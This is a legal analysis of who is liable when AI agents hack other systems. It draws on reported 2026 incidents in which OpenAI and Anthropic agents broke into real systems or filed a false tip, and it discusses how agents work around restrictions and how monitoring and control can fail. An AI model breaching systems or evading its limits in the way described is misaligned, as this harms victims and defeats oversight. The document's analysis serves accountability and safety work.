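Federal officials have shown little interest in extending the statute. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should concentrate on people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, a laboratory that lost control of a lawful test would be a low priority, however careless it had been. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law", which leaves open whether anyone has.

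An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to "illegally access" a computer. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, because a president cannot create a crime by executive order.

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks, and notes that an investigation may not lead to charges. State law may cover more conduct than the federal CFAA does. Arizona's computer-tampering statute covers some reckless disruption of computer services by a person acting without authority. That would fit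 a case in which an agent crashed a bank's website better than one in which it only read the bank's files.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). The investigation began before he sued the company on 1 June, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have started it. By early December 2026 no prosecutor appeared to have charged an AI company over the break-ins.

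### Crimes that require less than intent

Some offences require only recklessness or criminal negligence. They mostly protect people's lives and safety, and sometimes property.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI companies to the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked. A California case shows how this reasoning can lead to a conviction. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs in their apartment building. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs, and reports that Knoller ignored advice to muzzle them. The dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway. Knoller had not wanted anyone to die, but she knew the dogs were dangerous, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter.

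The comparison works only because somebody died, and some homicide offences don't require intent to kill. Burglary does require intent, so nobody would have charged Knoller with it if the dogs had got into the neighbour's apartment and damaged the furniture. Similarly, if a company's managers ignored several incidents in which its AI agent did something like shutting down a hospital's systems, and the agent then did shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, the company might be guilty of manslaughter. The same failings would not make it guilty of hacking if the agent only copied some files.

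What counts as reckless is also open to argument. The legal news site Above the Law compares OpenAI's July test to a crash test in which engineers remove the brakes on purpose. According to the site, disabling safeguards is the standard way to measure a model's hacking ability, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents contained. This is a fair defence of a first test, but it is weaker if, as LASST alleges, agents had already escaped and OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking a compromised system offline.

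Under the doctrine of **wilful blindness**, American courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Suppose Larkfield's head of purchasing sees that the agent keeps obtaining prices that no outsider should have, and he turns off its activity reports so that he will not find out how. A jury could find that he knew. If he never opened the reports because he was busy, he was only careless, and carelessness does not count as knowledge.

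**Corporate culture.** Australia's federal Criminal Code, which contains some of the country's hacking offences, allows a prosecutor to prove a company's intent through its culture. If Larkfield's managers praised the agent for finding secret prices and mocked anyone who asked how it got them, that would be good evidence of intent. But the Code also requires that an employee, agent or officer of the company committed the physical act, and "agent" there almost certainly means a legal person, not software. The culture provisions could therefore help prove Larkfield's intent, but a prosecutor would still have to show that one of these people committed the act.

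**Corporate manslaughter.** This British offence suits cases involving AI systems better than most crimes do, because the prosecutor does not have to find one guilty individual. Suppose a self-driving Larkfield van killed a pedestrian after directors had dismissed test results showing that it could not recognise people at night. A jury could judge how the firm had managed the vans without deciding what the software intended. The offence applies only to deaths, though, so it does not help the rival.

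### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

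In 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Federal crash investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of backup drivers. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

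*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses the case to argue that blame can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. That argument is partly fair. Vasquez did not design the software, but she could have braked, and her job was to watch the road.

The case is weak authority for the view that companies are safe from prosecution. It was one prosecutor's decision, not a court's ruling, and came months before the federal investigators published their full findings. It shows why prosecutors prefer to charge a person when they can. A video of a driver looking at her phone is much easier to explain to a jury than a series of decisions about software and staffing. Larkfield's purchasing agent has nobody in Vasquez's role. If nobody was supposed to be watching it, there is no individual to charge and so no crime to attribute to the firm.

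### Lying about it afterwards

After an AI system causes harm, people have to decide what to tell the authorities, and those decisions can be crimes under ordinary criminal law. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging.

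Prosecutors charged Cruise for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, not for the collision. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting the false report and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, with a $500,000 criminal fine. The agency had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million.

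Nobody had to decide whether the taxi could have a guilty mind, because the offence was that people left information out of a report. Prosecutors could take the same approach after a hack. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). An employee who deleted an agent's logs to mislead investigators could commit a serious crime even if nobody committed one through the hack. Under the federal rule, the company would also be guilty if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit.

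However, this route punishes only dishonesty. A company that recklessly let its agent break into 50 systems and then reported everything truthfully would not have committed a crime of this kind.

### Proposals to supply the missing mind

**The extended corporate mind.** In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis proposes to find the guilty mind in the company's own software. He borrows an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, so the address is part of what he believes. If this is right, the information in a company's algorithms can be part of what the company knows.

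The purchasing agent's log would then be evidence that Larkfield knew about the break-in, even though nobody had read it. This makes sense for information a company relies on. Larkfield should not be able to deny knowing its customers' addresses just because only its computers hold them. It is a much bigger step to say that Larkfield intended to commit a crime because a program it had bought chose to commit one. Otto trusts his notebook and acts on it, but the careful Larkfield had told the agent not to do what it did.

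Another of Slabe's objections is to Diamantis's related proposal to treat AI systems as employees. Under that proposal, courts would infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, because software has none. A single break-in would not establish a pattern, and investigating an AI system's behaviour is complex and expensive. Slabe also dislikes a rule under which a company's precautions would make no difference to its guilt.

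**Functional intent.** A court could instead judge intent by behaviour. If the agent tried one password after another and changed its approach whenever the rival blocked it, it was acting like someone who intended to get in. Juries already infer a human defendant's intent in much the same way. But AI models can respond differently to the same input, as Just Security notes, so running the agent again may not show why it acted as it did the first time. And even if the agent had something like intent, Larkfield would not necessarily deserve blame for it. Silver's objection to convicting a firm for an employee's blackmail is stronger here, because the employee could explain herself in court.

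**Operational agency.** Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the humans who built and used it, rather than try to find a guilty mind in the software. A court would look at how the system pursued its goals, what consequences it could predict and what safeguards it had. It would then draw a diagram of who and what influenced the harm, and divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates smaller agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the agents cannot be sued.

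The method would draw attention to the goal Larkfield set, the access it granted and the limits it left out. This is useful in a negligence claim and could help prove recklessness. It cannot make a careless company guilty of an offence that requires intent, because evidence of carelessness, however strong, does not prove intent.

**Failing to prevent AI harm.** Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The existing offence would not work, because it requires a fraud by an associated person and an AI agent is not a person. Under Slabe's version, the prosecutor would have to prove that:

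1. an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute
2. the defendant developed and deployed the system, whether for the public or only internally

The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and used due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence in which the defendant has the burden of proof.

This proposal is the most promising of the four, because it punishes the company for its own conduct and avoids debate about what software can intend. It also puts the burden on the side that has the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, only OpenAI could say in detail how it had contained its agents.

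Parliament or Congress would have to define harm carefully. If Larkfield's agent honestly finds cheaper boxes and the firm then wins a $150,000 contract from its rival, the agent has in a sense caused the rival a loss. Slabe deliberately avoids requiring that the AI's act would have been a crime if a human had done it, but some requirement like that would exclude ordinary competition. Arlen and Kornhauser object to due-care defences because a company that expects to be acquitted has no reason to report what happened, and the same objection applies to this offence.

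Slabe expects the offence to lead to few convictions and hopes that its main effect would be to change how companies behave. British experience with corporate manslaughter suggests that the expectation of few convictions is realistic.

### The bill in Congress

By 1 October 2026, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The operator is the deployer, such as Larkfield. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the terms. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The bill requires more before an operator is liable,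 including that it knew of the danger.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the bill would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting developers. By now almost any developer of an advanced agent should know that it might be able to hack, so most trials would be about whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Unlike Slabe's offence, the bill's would apparently require the prosecutor to prove that they were unreasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Prison is a severe penalty for negligence, and Congress may well prefer to limit it to people who were at least reckless.

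Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). A chatbot cannot commit a crime under present law, so lawmakers would have to specify in such a statute whose state of mind counts.

### The purchasing agent

The table shows whether a court could convict Larkfield under current law, assuming the prosecutor can prove the facts. In every row, the agent has guessed a rival's password and copied the rival's prices.

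| What the humans did | Federal law | English law |
|---|---|---|
| They limited and monitored the agent, and nobody knew | No | No |
| They never opened an alert about the passwords | Probably no | Probably no |
| A junior buyer understood the alert and sent the agent back for more prices | Probably yes | No |
| The head of purchasing did that | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| A junior buyer deleted the log to protect Larkfield from a criminal investigation | Yes | No |

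The second row is where the civil and criminal answers differ most, since ignoring the alert would probably make Larkfield liable in negligence.

In the third row, the junior buyer uses the agent as a tool and wants to help the firm. That is enough to convict Larkfield under the federal rule, but not in England, because the buyer, though guilty himself, is not a senior manager. The head of purchasing probably is a senior manager, since he manages a substantial part of the firm's activities, and obtaining prices is part of his job.

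If a federal court convicted Larkfield of one felony over the break-in, the maximum fine would normally be $500,000, because that is more than twice the rival's $200,000 loss. But a prosecutor would first have to decide the case was worth bringing, and might well not charge a firm that reported a single intrusion and dismissed the buyer.

Larkfield's staff can also commit a crime by using the prices the agent copied. If the prices are a trade secret, federal law makes it an offence to possess them knowing they were stolen and intending to profit at the owner's expense. A manager who keeps undercutting the rival after reading its letter has a guilty mind of his own, so the prosecutor no longer needs to find one in the agent. A defence lawyer might still argue that software cannot steal.

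A developer that sells an AI agent is not guilty of a crime merely because a customer might misuse it. To convict the developer as an accomplice, a prosecutor would have to prove that it meant to help the customer commit the crime. In 2014 prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. They won convictions against executives of Backpage, a website whose staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to hide what was for sale. A developer that sells the same general-purpose agent to everyone looks more like FedEx, while one that advertised a tool for getting past competitors' passwords would look more like Backpage.

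The proposed laws would treat Larkfield and the developer differently. Slabe's offence, as worded, applies to a company that both developed and deployed the system. It would cover OpenAI's internal tests but not Larkfield, which only bought its agent, and it might not cover a developer whose customers deploy the system. The Hawley–Murphy bill would cover both companies, but Larkfield would probably still be safe if it was careful and had no idea its agent might hack anyone, while the developer would have to defend its safeguards.

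## What a firm that uses AI agents should do before and after an incident

Larkfield Parcels cannot guarantee that its AI purchasing agent will never break into another firm's computers, but it can make a break-in less likely and prepare for the legal consequences. Most precautions help in both civil and criminal cases. They are evidence that Larkfield took reasonable care, which matters in a negligence claim, and that nobody at the firm wanted the break-in, which matters in a prosecution for hacking because carelessness is not enough to convict.

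### Before the agent starts work

**A firm should write down what its agent may do.** Larkfield might let its agent compare prices on public websites and order up to $5,000 of goods from approved suppliers, and forbid it to use any password Larkfield has not given it. The document should also cover delegation, because some agents can create other agents or hire people online. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the person he acts for consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach that person. For an AI agent, it is simpler to require approval every time it delegates.

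Written limits help in both cases. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Alston & Bird, warns about giving vague instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities. If the agent then breaks into a system, a court might have to consider whether the break-in was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it. That would stretch the usual meaning of "knowingly", and clear limits make it even harder for a prosecutor to argue.

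**Larkfield should limit the agent's access to match.** An agent can still do what its instructions forbid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Larkfield should give its agent a separate account with a spending limit and block every website the agent does not need. This is the most useful step in both cases, because it may prevent the harm altogether.

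**The firm should name a person responsible for the agent.** This person needs the authority to switch the agent off, enough time to read its alerts, and a deputy to cover holidays. Naming someone mainly helps in the civil case, since an unread alert is strong evidence of carelessness. In a criminal case, it can help or hurt Larkfield. If the manager stops the agent at the first warning, that is good evidence for Larkfield, but a manager who understands the warning and lets the agent continue may have the guilty mind that the prosecutor needs to prove.

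Alston & Bird recommend **keeping records** of the agent's permissions, instructions, approvals, activity and security alerts. These can help in both cases by showing what Larkfield intended and how it responded. They can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed one of the four break-ins, a January 2026 incident. It found it in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Some agents write out their reasoning, but Kolt cautions that this may not accurately reflect how they reached a decision, so Larkfield should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

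Larkfield could test the agent on a dummy website by asking it for a price that is available only behind a password and checking whether it stops. It should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Testing helps most in the civil case. In a criminal case it matters mainly for offences with a due-diligence defence, which the main hacking laws lack. But if an employee uses the agent to commit a federal crime, all these controls may count towards the compliance credit that reduces Larkfield's fine.

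**A firm should settle indemnities with the developer.** Their contract can set how much of any damages the developer will reimburse. This helps only with civil liability, because the two companies cannot decide by contract which of them is guilty of a crime. Suppose Larkfield pays the developer $30,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the rival wins $200,000 from Larkfield because of the developer's mistake, Larkfield recovers $30,000 and bears the other $170,000. The contract does not bind the rival, which can still sue either company.

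### Which ways of managing people still work

Kolt groups the usual ways of controlling a human agent into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and argues that all three work less well on AI agents.

**Incentives** fail because an AI agent does not, by default, care about a bonus. A developer might be able to make it want money, but this would create the conflict of interest that employers try to avoid. A purchasing agent that wanted money might favour suppliers who paid it. Kolt adds that the problem is often competence rather than motivation, as when a customer-service agent answers an unfamiliar question incorrectly.

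The incidents of 2026 fit that description only partly. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not otherwise finish a task. Such an agent may be very competent, but it treats getting past a restriction as part of the task, and a more capable agent may be better at doing so.

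Incentives still work on the people who manage the agent. If Larkfield's head of purchasing earns a bonus for every dollar he saves, he has a reason to give the agent loose instructions. Larkfield could withhold the bonus if he removes the agent's limits without approval.

**Monitoring** carries over in part. An agent can produce a far more detailed record than any employee would, but people cannot read it all. If Larkfield's agent performs 100,000 tasks a year and a person spends one minute checking each, that takes about 1,670 hours, nearly a full-time job, so the firm would save little labor by replacing its human buyer. If software instead picks out the riskiest 1 percent of tasks and a person spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 170 hours.

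That software may itself be an AI agent. Kolt considers this promising but risky, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it watches, and people may trust the system too much. Kolt also points out that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't prevent them. That is true of a log that somebody reads the next morning, but less true of a check that holds an unusual action until a person approves it.

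**Enforcement** carries over least from employees to AI agents. Dismissal, fines and disgrace deter people, but an AI agent has no salary or reputation that it wants to protect. Larkfield can still switch it off. This may be expensive if nobody else can order supplies, so the firm needs a way to work without the agent for a few days. Unlike a dishonest buyer, an agent can also have copies, which probably all share its flaw, so Larkfield must deal with every one.

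### What insurance covers

When Larkfield's driver hit the pedestrian, the firm's insurer paid all but $10,000 of the damages. Larkfield should not expect the same coverage if its AI agent breaks into a rival's system, even if a court finds the firm negligent. The table shows how typical business policies might apply to the rival's $200,000 loss.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Would it pay the rival? |
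|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental injury and damage to physical property | Probably not |
| Cyber | Attacks on the policyholder's own systems and leaks of data it holds | Doubtful |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in services that the policyholder sells | Probably not |
| Directors and officers | Claims about how directors and managers ran the company | Only if the rival sues one of them, and perhaps not then |

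Since 2025, some insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any claim based on the use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These apply to generative AI, which creates content such as text or computer code.

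If the purchasing agent orders the wrong cleaning fluid and its fumes injure a customer at the depot, an ordinary general liability policy would normally cover her claim. But the insurer might refuse to pay if the policy has an AI exclusion. Larkfield should ask its insurer in writing whether the agent's actions are covered. If they aren't, Larkfield may be able to buy the missing cover separately, since some specialist firms now sell insurance for AI failures.

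Insurance is of little use against a criminal fine. Courts in many places refuse to enforce a policy that covers such fines, because the insurer would bear the punishment and the policyholder would have less reason to obey the law. Many policies also exclude fines. An insurer may still pay for a criminal defence, often on condition that the policyholder repays the money if convicted. This cover can be valuable because a defence may cost far more than the maximum fine, as it did in the Pinto case.

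### The first hours after an incident

If Larkfield discovers that the agent has been in the rival's system, it should first **stop the agent** by cutting off its accounts and connections, without deleting it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its own incidents, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Stopping the agent limits the damages in a civil case. It also helps in a criminal case, by preventing an accidental intrusion from becoming one that a manager knowingly allowed to continue.

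At the same time, Larkfield should **preserve its records**. Many systems delete old logs automatically, so Larkfield should turn that off. It should also save the agent's instructions and settings and ask the developer to keep the version of the model that was running, because a later version may behave differently. If a party to an American federal lawsuit destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Destroying evidence to obstruct a criminal investigation is a crime.

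### Telling victims and the authorities

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of earlier test and training runs.

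OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Staff read the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026).

OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). The company later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and, on 6 October, admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had mishandled the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

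The company's reason for waiting was understandable, since first accounts are often wrong and a victim can quote them in court. But a company can say which system its agent entered, when, and how before it has a full explanation. The government agency could have started repairs with that information in August. The agency had some delays of its own, but a call to its security staff would probably have avoided the day and a half that the message sat in an inbox.

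The second incident was in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date CBS News also gives. The website had marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, Fortune reported.

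The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. A more convincing false tip could have wasted detectives' time or upset the victim's family. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, which is another reason to check an agent's records while the agent is working.

Larkfield should call the rival's security staff as soon as it has confirmed the break-in, and follow up in writing. In the civil case, early notice lets the rival change its passwords before its losses grow. If personal data was exposed, the rival may also have a legal deadline for reporting the breach, which it cannot act on until it knows. In the criminal case, a prompt, voluntary report to prosecutors may earn leniency. Larkfield should limit the first notice to confirmed facts and leave questions of blame until later.

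### Investigating and fixing the cause

Larkfield should have a lawyer direct the investigation so that as much of it as possible falls under legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. This helps in both cases because employees can speak more openly and the firm can get frank advice.

Privilege protects the communications but not the facts, so the rival could demand the agent's log but not the lawyer's memo about what the log means. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. In England, the rule for legal advice is narrower and covers only employees whom the company has authorised to seek that advice.

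Hiring a consultant through a lawyer may not keep the consultant's report confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Larkfield might ask for one report on how to repair its systems and a separate one for its lawyers.

The last step is to **fix the cause**. American federal courts generally do not let a victim use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent before, so a manager has less reason to worry that an improvement will look like an admission that the old system was unsafe. The victim may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was possible if the company denies it. Prosecutors also consider what a company has done to put things right, so fixing the cause helps in the criminal case, and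 it matters even more if the agent breaks in somewhere again.

### After the first incident

A first incident changes what counts as reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose Larkfield could block its agent from unapproved websites for $5,000 a year, and a break-in by the agent would cost the victim $200,000. If Larkfield reasonably puts the chance of a break-in at one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $200 a year, and the precaution looks excessive. After the agent has broken in once, one in ten may be a better estimate. The expected loss is then $20,000 a year, and Larkfield would find it hard to defend not spending the $5,000. Juries rarely do this calculation, but they can follow the same reasoning.

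Kolt suggests that the law could extend the rule on negligent hiring and supervision to AI. Continuing to use an agent after it had hacked somebody would then be like keeping a driver who had run several red lights. Kolt also questions whether the law should limit liability to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so unpredictable. As long as that limit remains, a firm's past incidents will be some of the victim's best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. This is especially true in California, where AB 316 prevents the firm from simply blaming the AI.

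A firm can also learn from incidents at other firms. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and encourages other laboratories to do the same. An incident is a more useful warning when it resembles the firm's own use of agents. A hacking test that goes wrong in a laboratory is weak evidence about an agent that buys cardboard boxes. The Medicare breach is more relevant to Larkfield because the agent involved was only supposed to gather information, although it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

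In a criminal case, earlier incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. Alston & Bird adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could influence whether a court finds intent.

### The White House deadlines

AI developers may soon have more specific standards to meet. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the White House announced dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

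- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant partly "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins are good examples of such access.

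Because the commitments are voluntary, a victim could not win damages merely by showing that a company had missed a deadline. But when courts decide what reasonable care requires, they often look at what comparable firms do. If five of the companies had working controls by February and the sixth did not, a victim could argue that the controls were practical and that the sixth company had recognised the need for them.

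Meeting the deadlines would not guarantee a successful defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Stan points out that the commitments also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor in December and learn nothing from it for a year.

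Larkfield did not sign the accord, and nobody would expect a parcel firm to audit an AI model. But if audits become normal, a court might expect Larkfield to ask the model's developer for the results before giving the agent access to the internet.

### When records prove knowledge

The records that show Larkfield's care can also be used against it. Suppose a test report in March says that the agent guessed a password in two of 500 trials. If Larkfield blocks the agent from entering passwords and tests it again, the report is excellent evidence of care. If Larkfield does nothing and the agent breaks into the rival's system in April, the report shows that the firm knew of the danger. The rival would use it to prove negligence, and a prosecutor could use it to prove recklessness if recklessness is enough for the offence.

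Testing less and recording less is a poor strategy, even though a firm that never found out has some legal advantage when a crime requires knowledge. A firm without records will struggle to prove that it was careful or to discover a break-in before the victim does, and a manager who deliberately avoids finding out may be treated as having known.

Larkfield can lawfully delete old logs on a fixed schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation. It should keep its test reports longer, assign each warning to a named person with a deadline, and record what that person decided and why. If its staff do not have time to follow up on the warnings, Larkfield should give the agent less work or less access.
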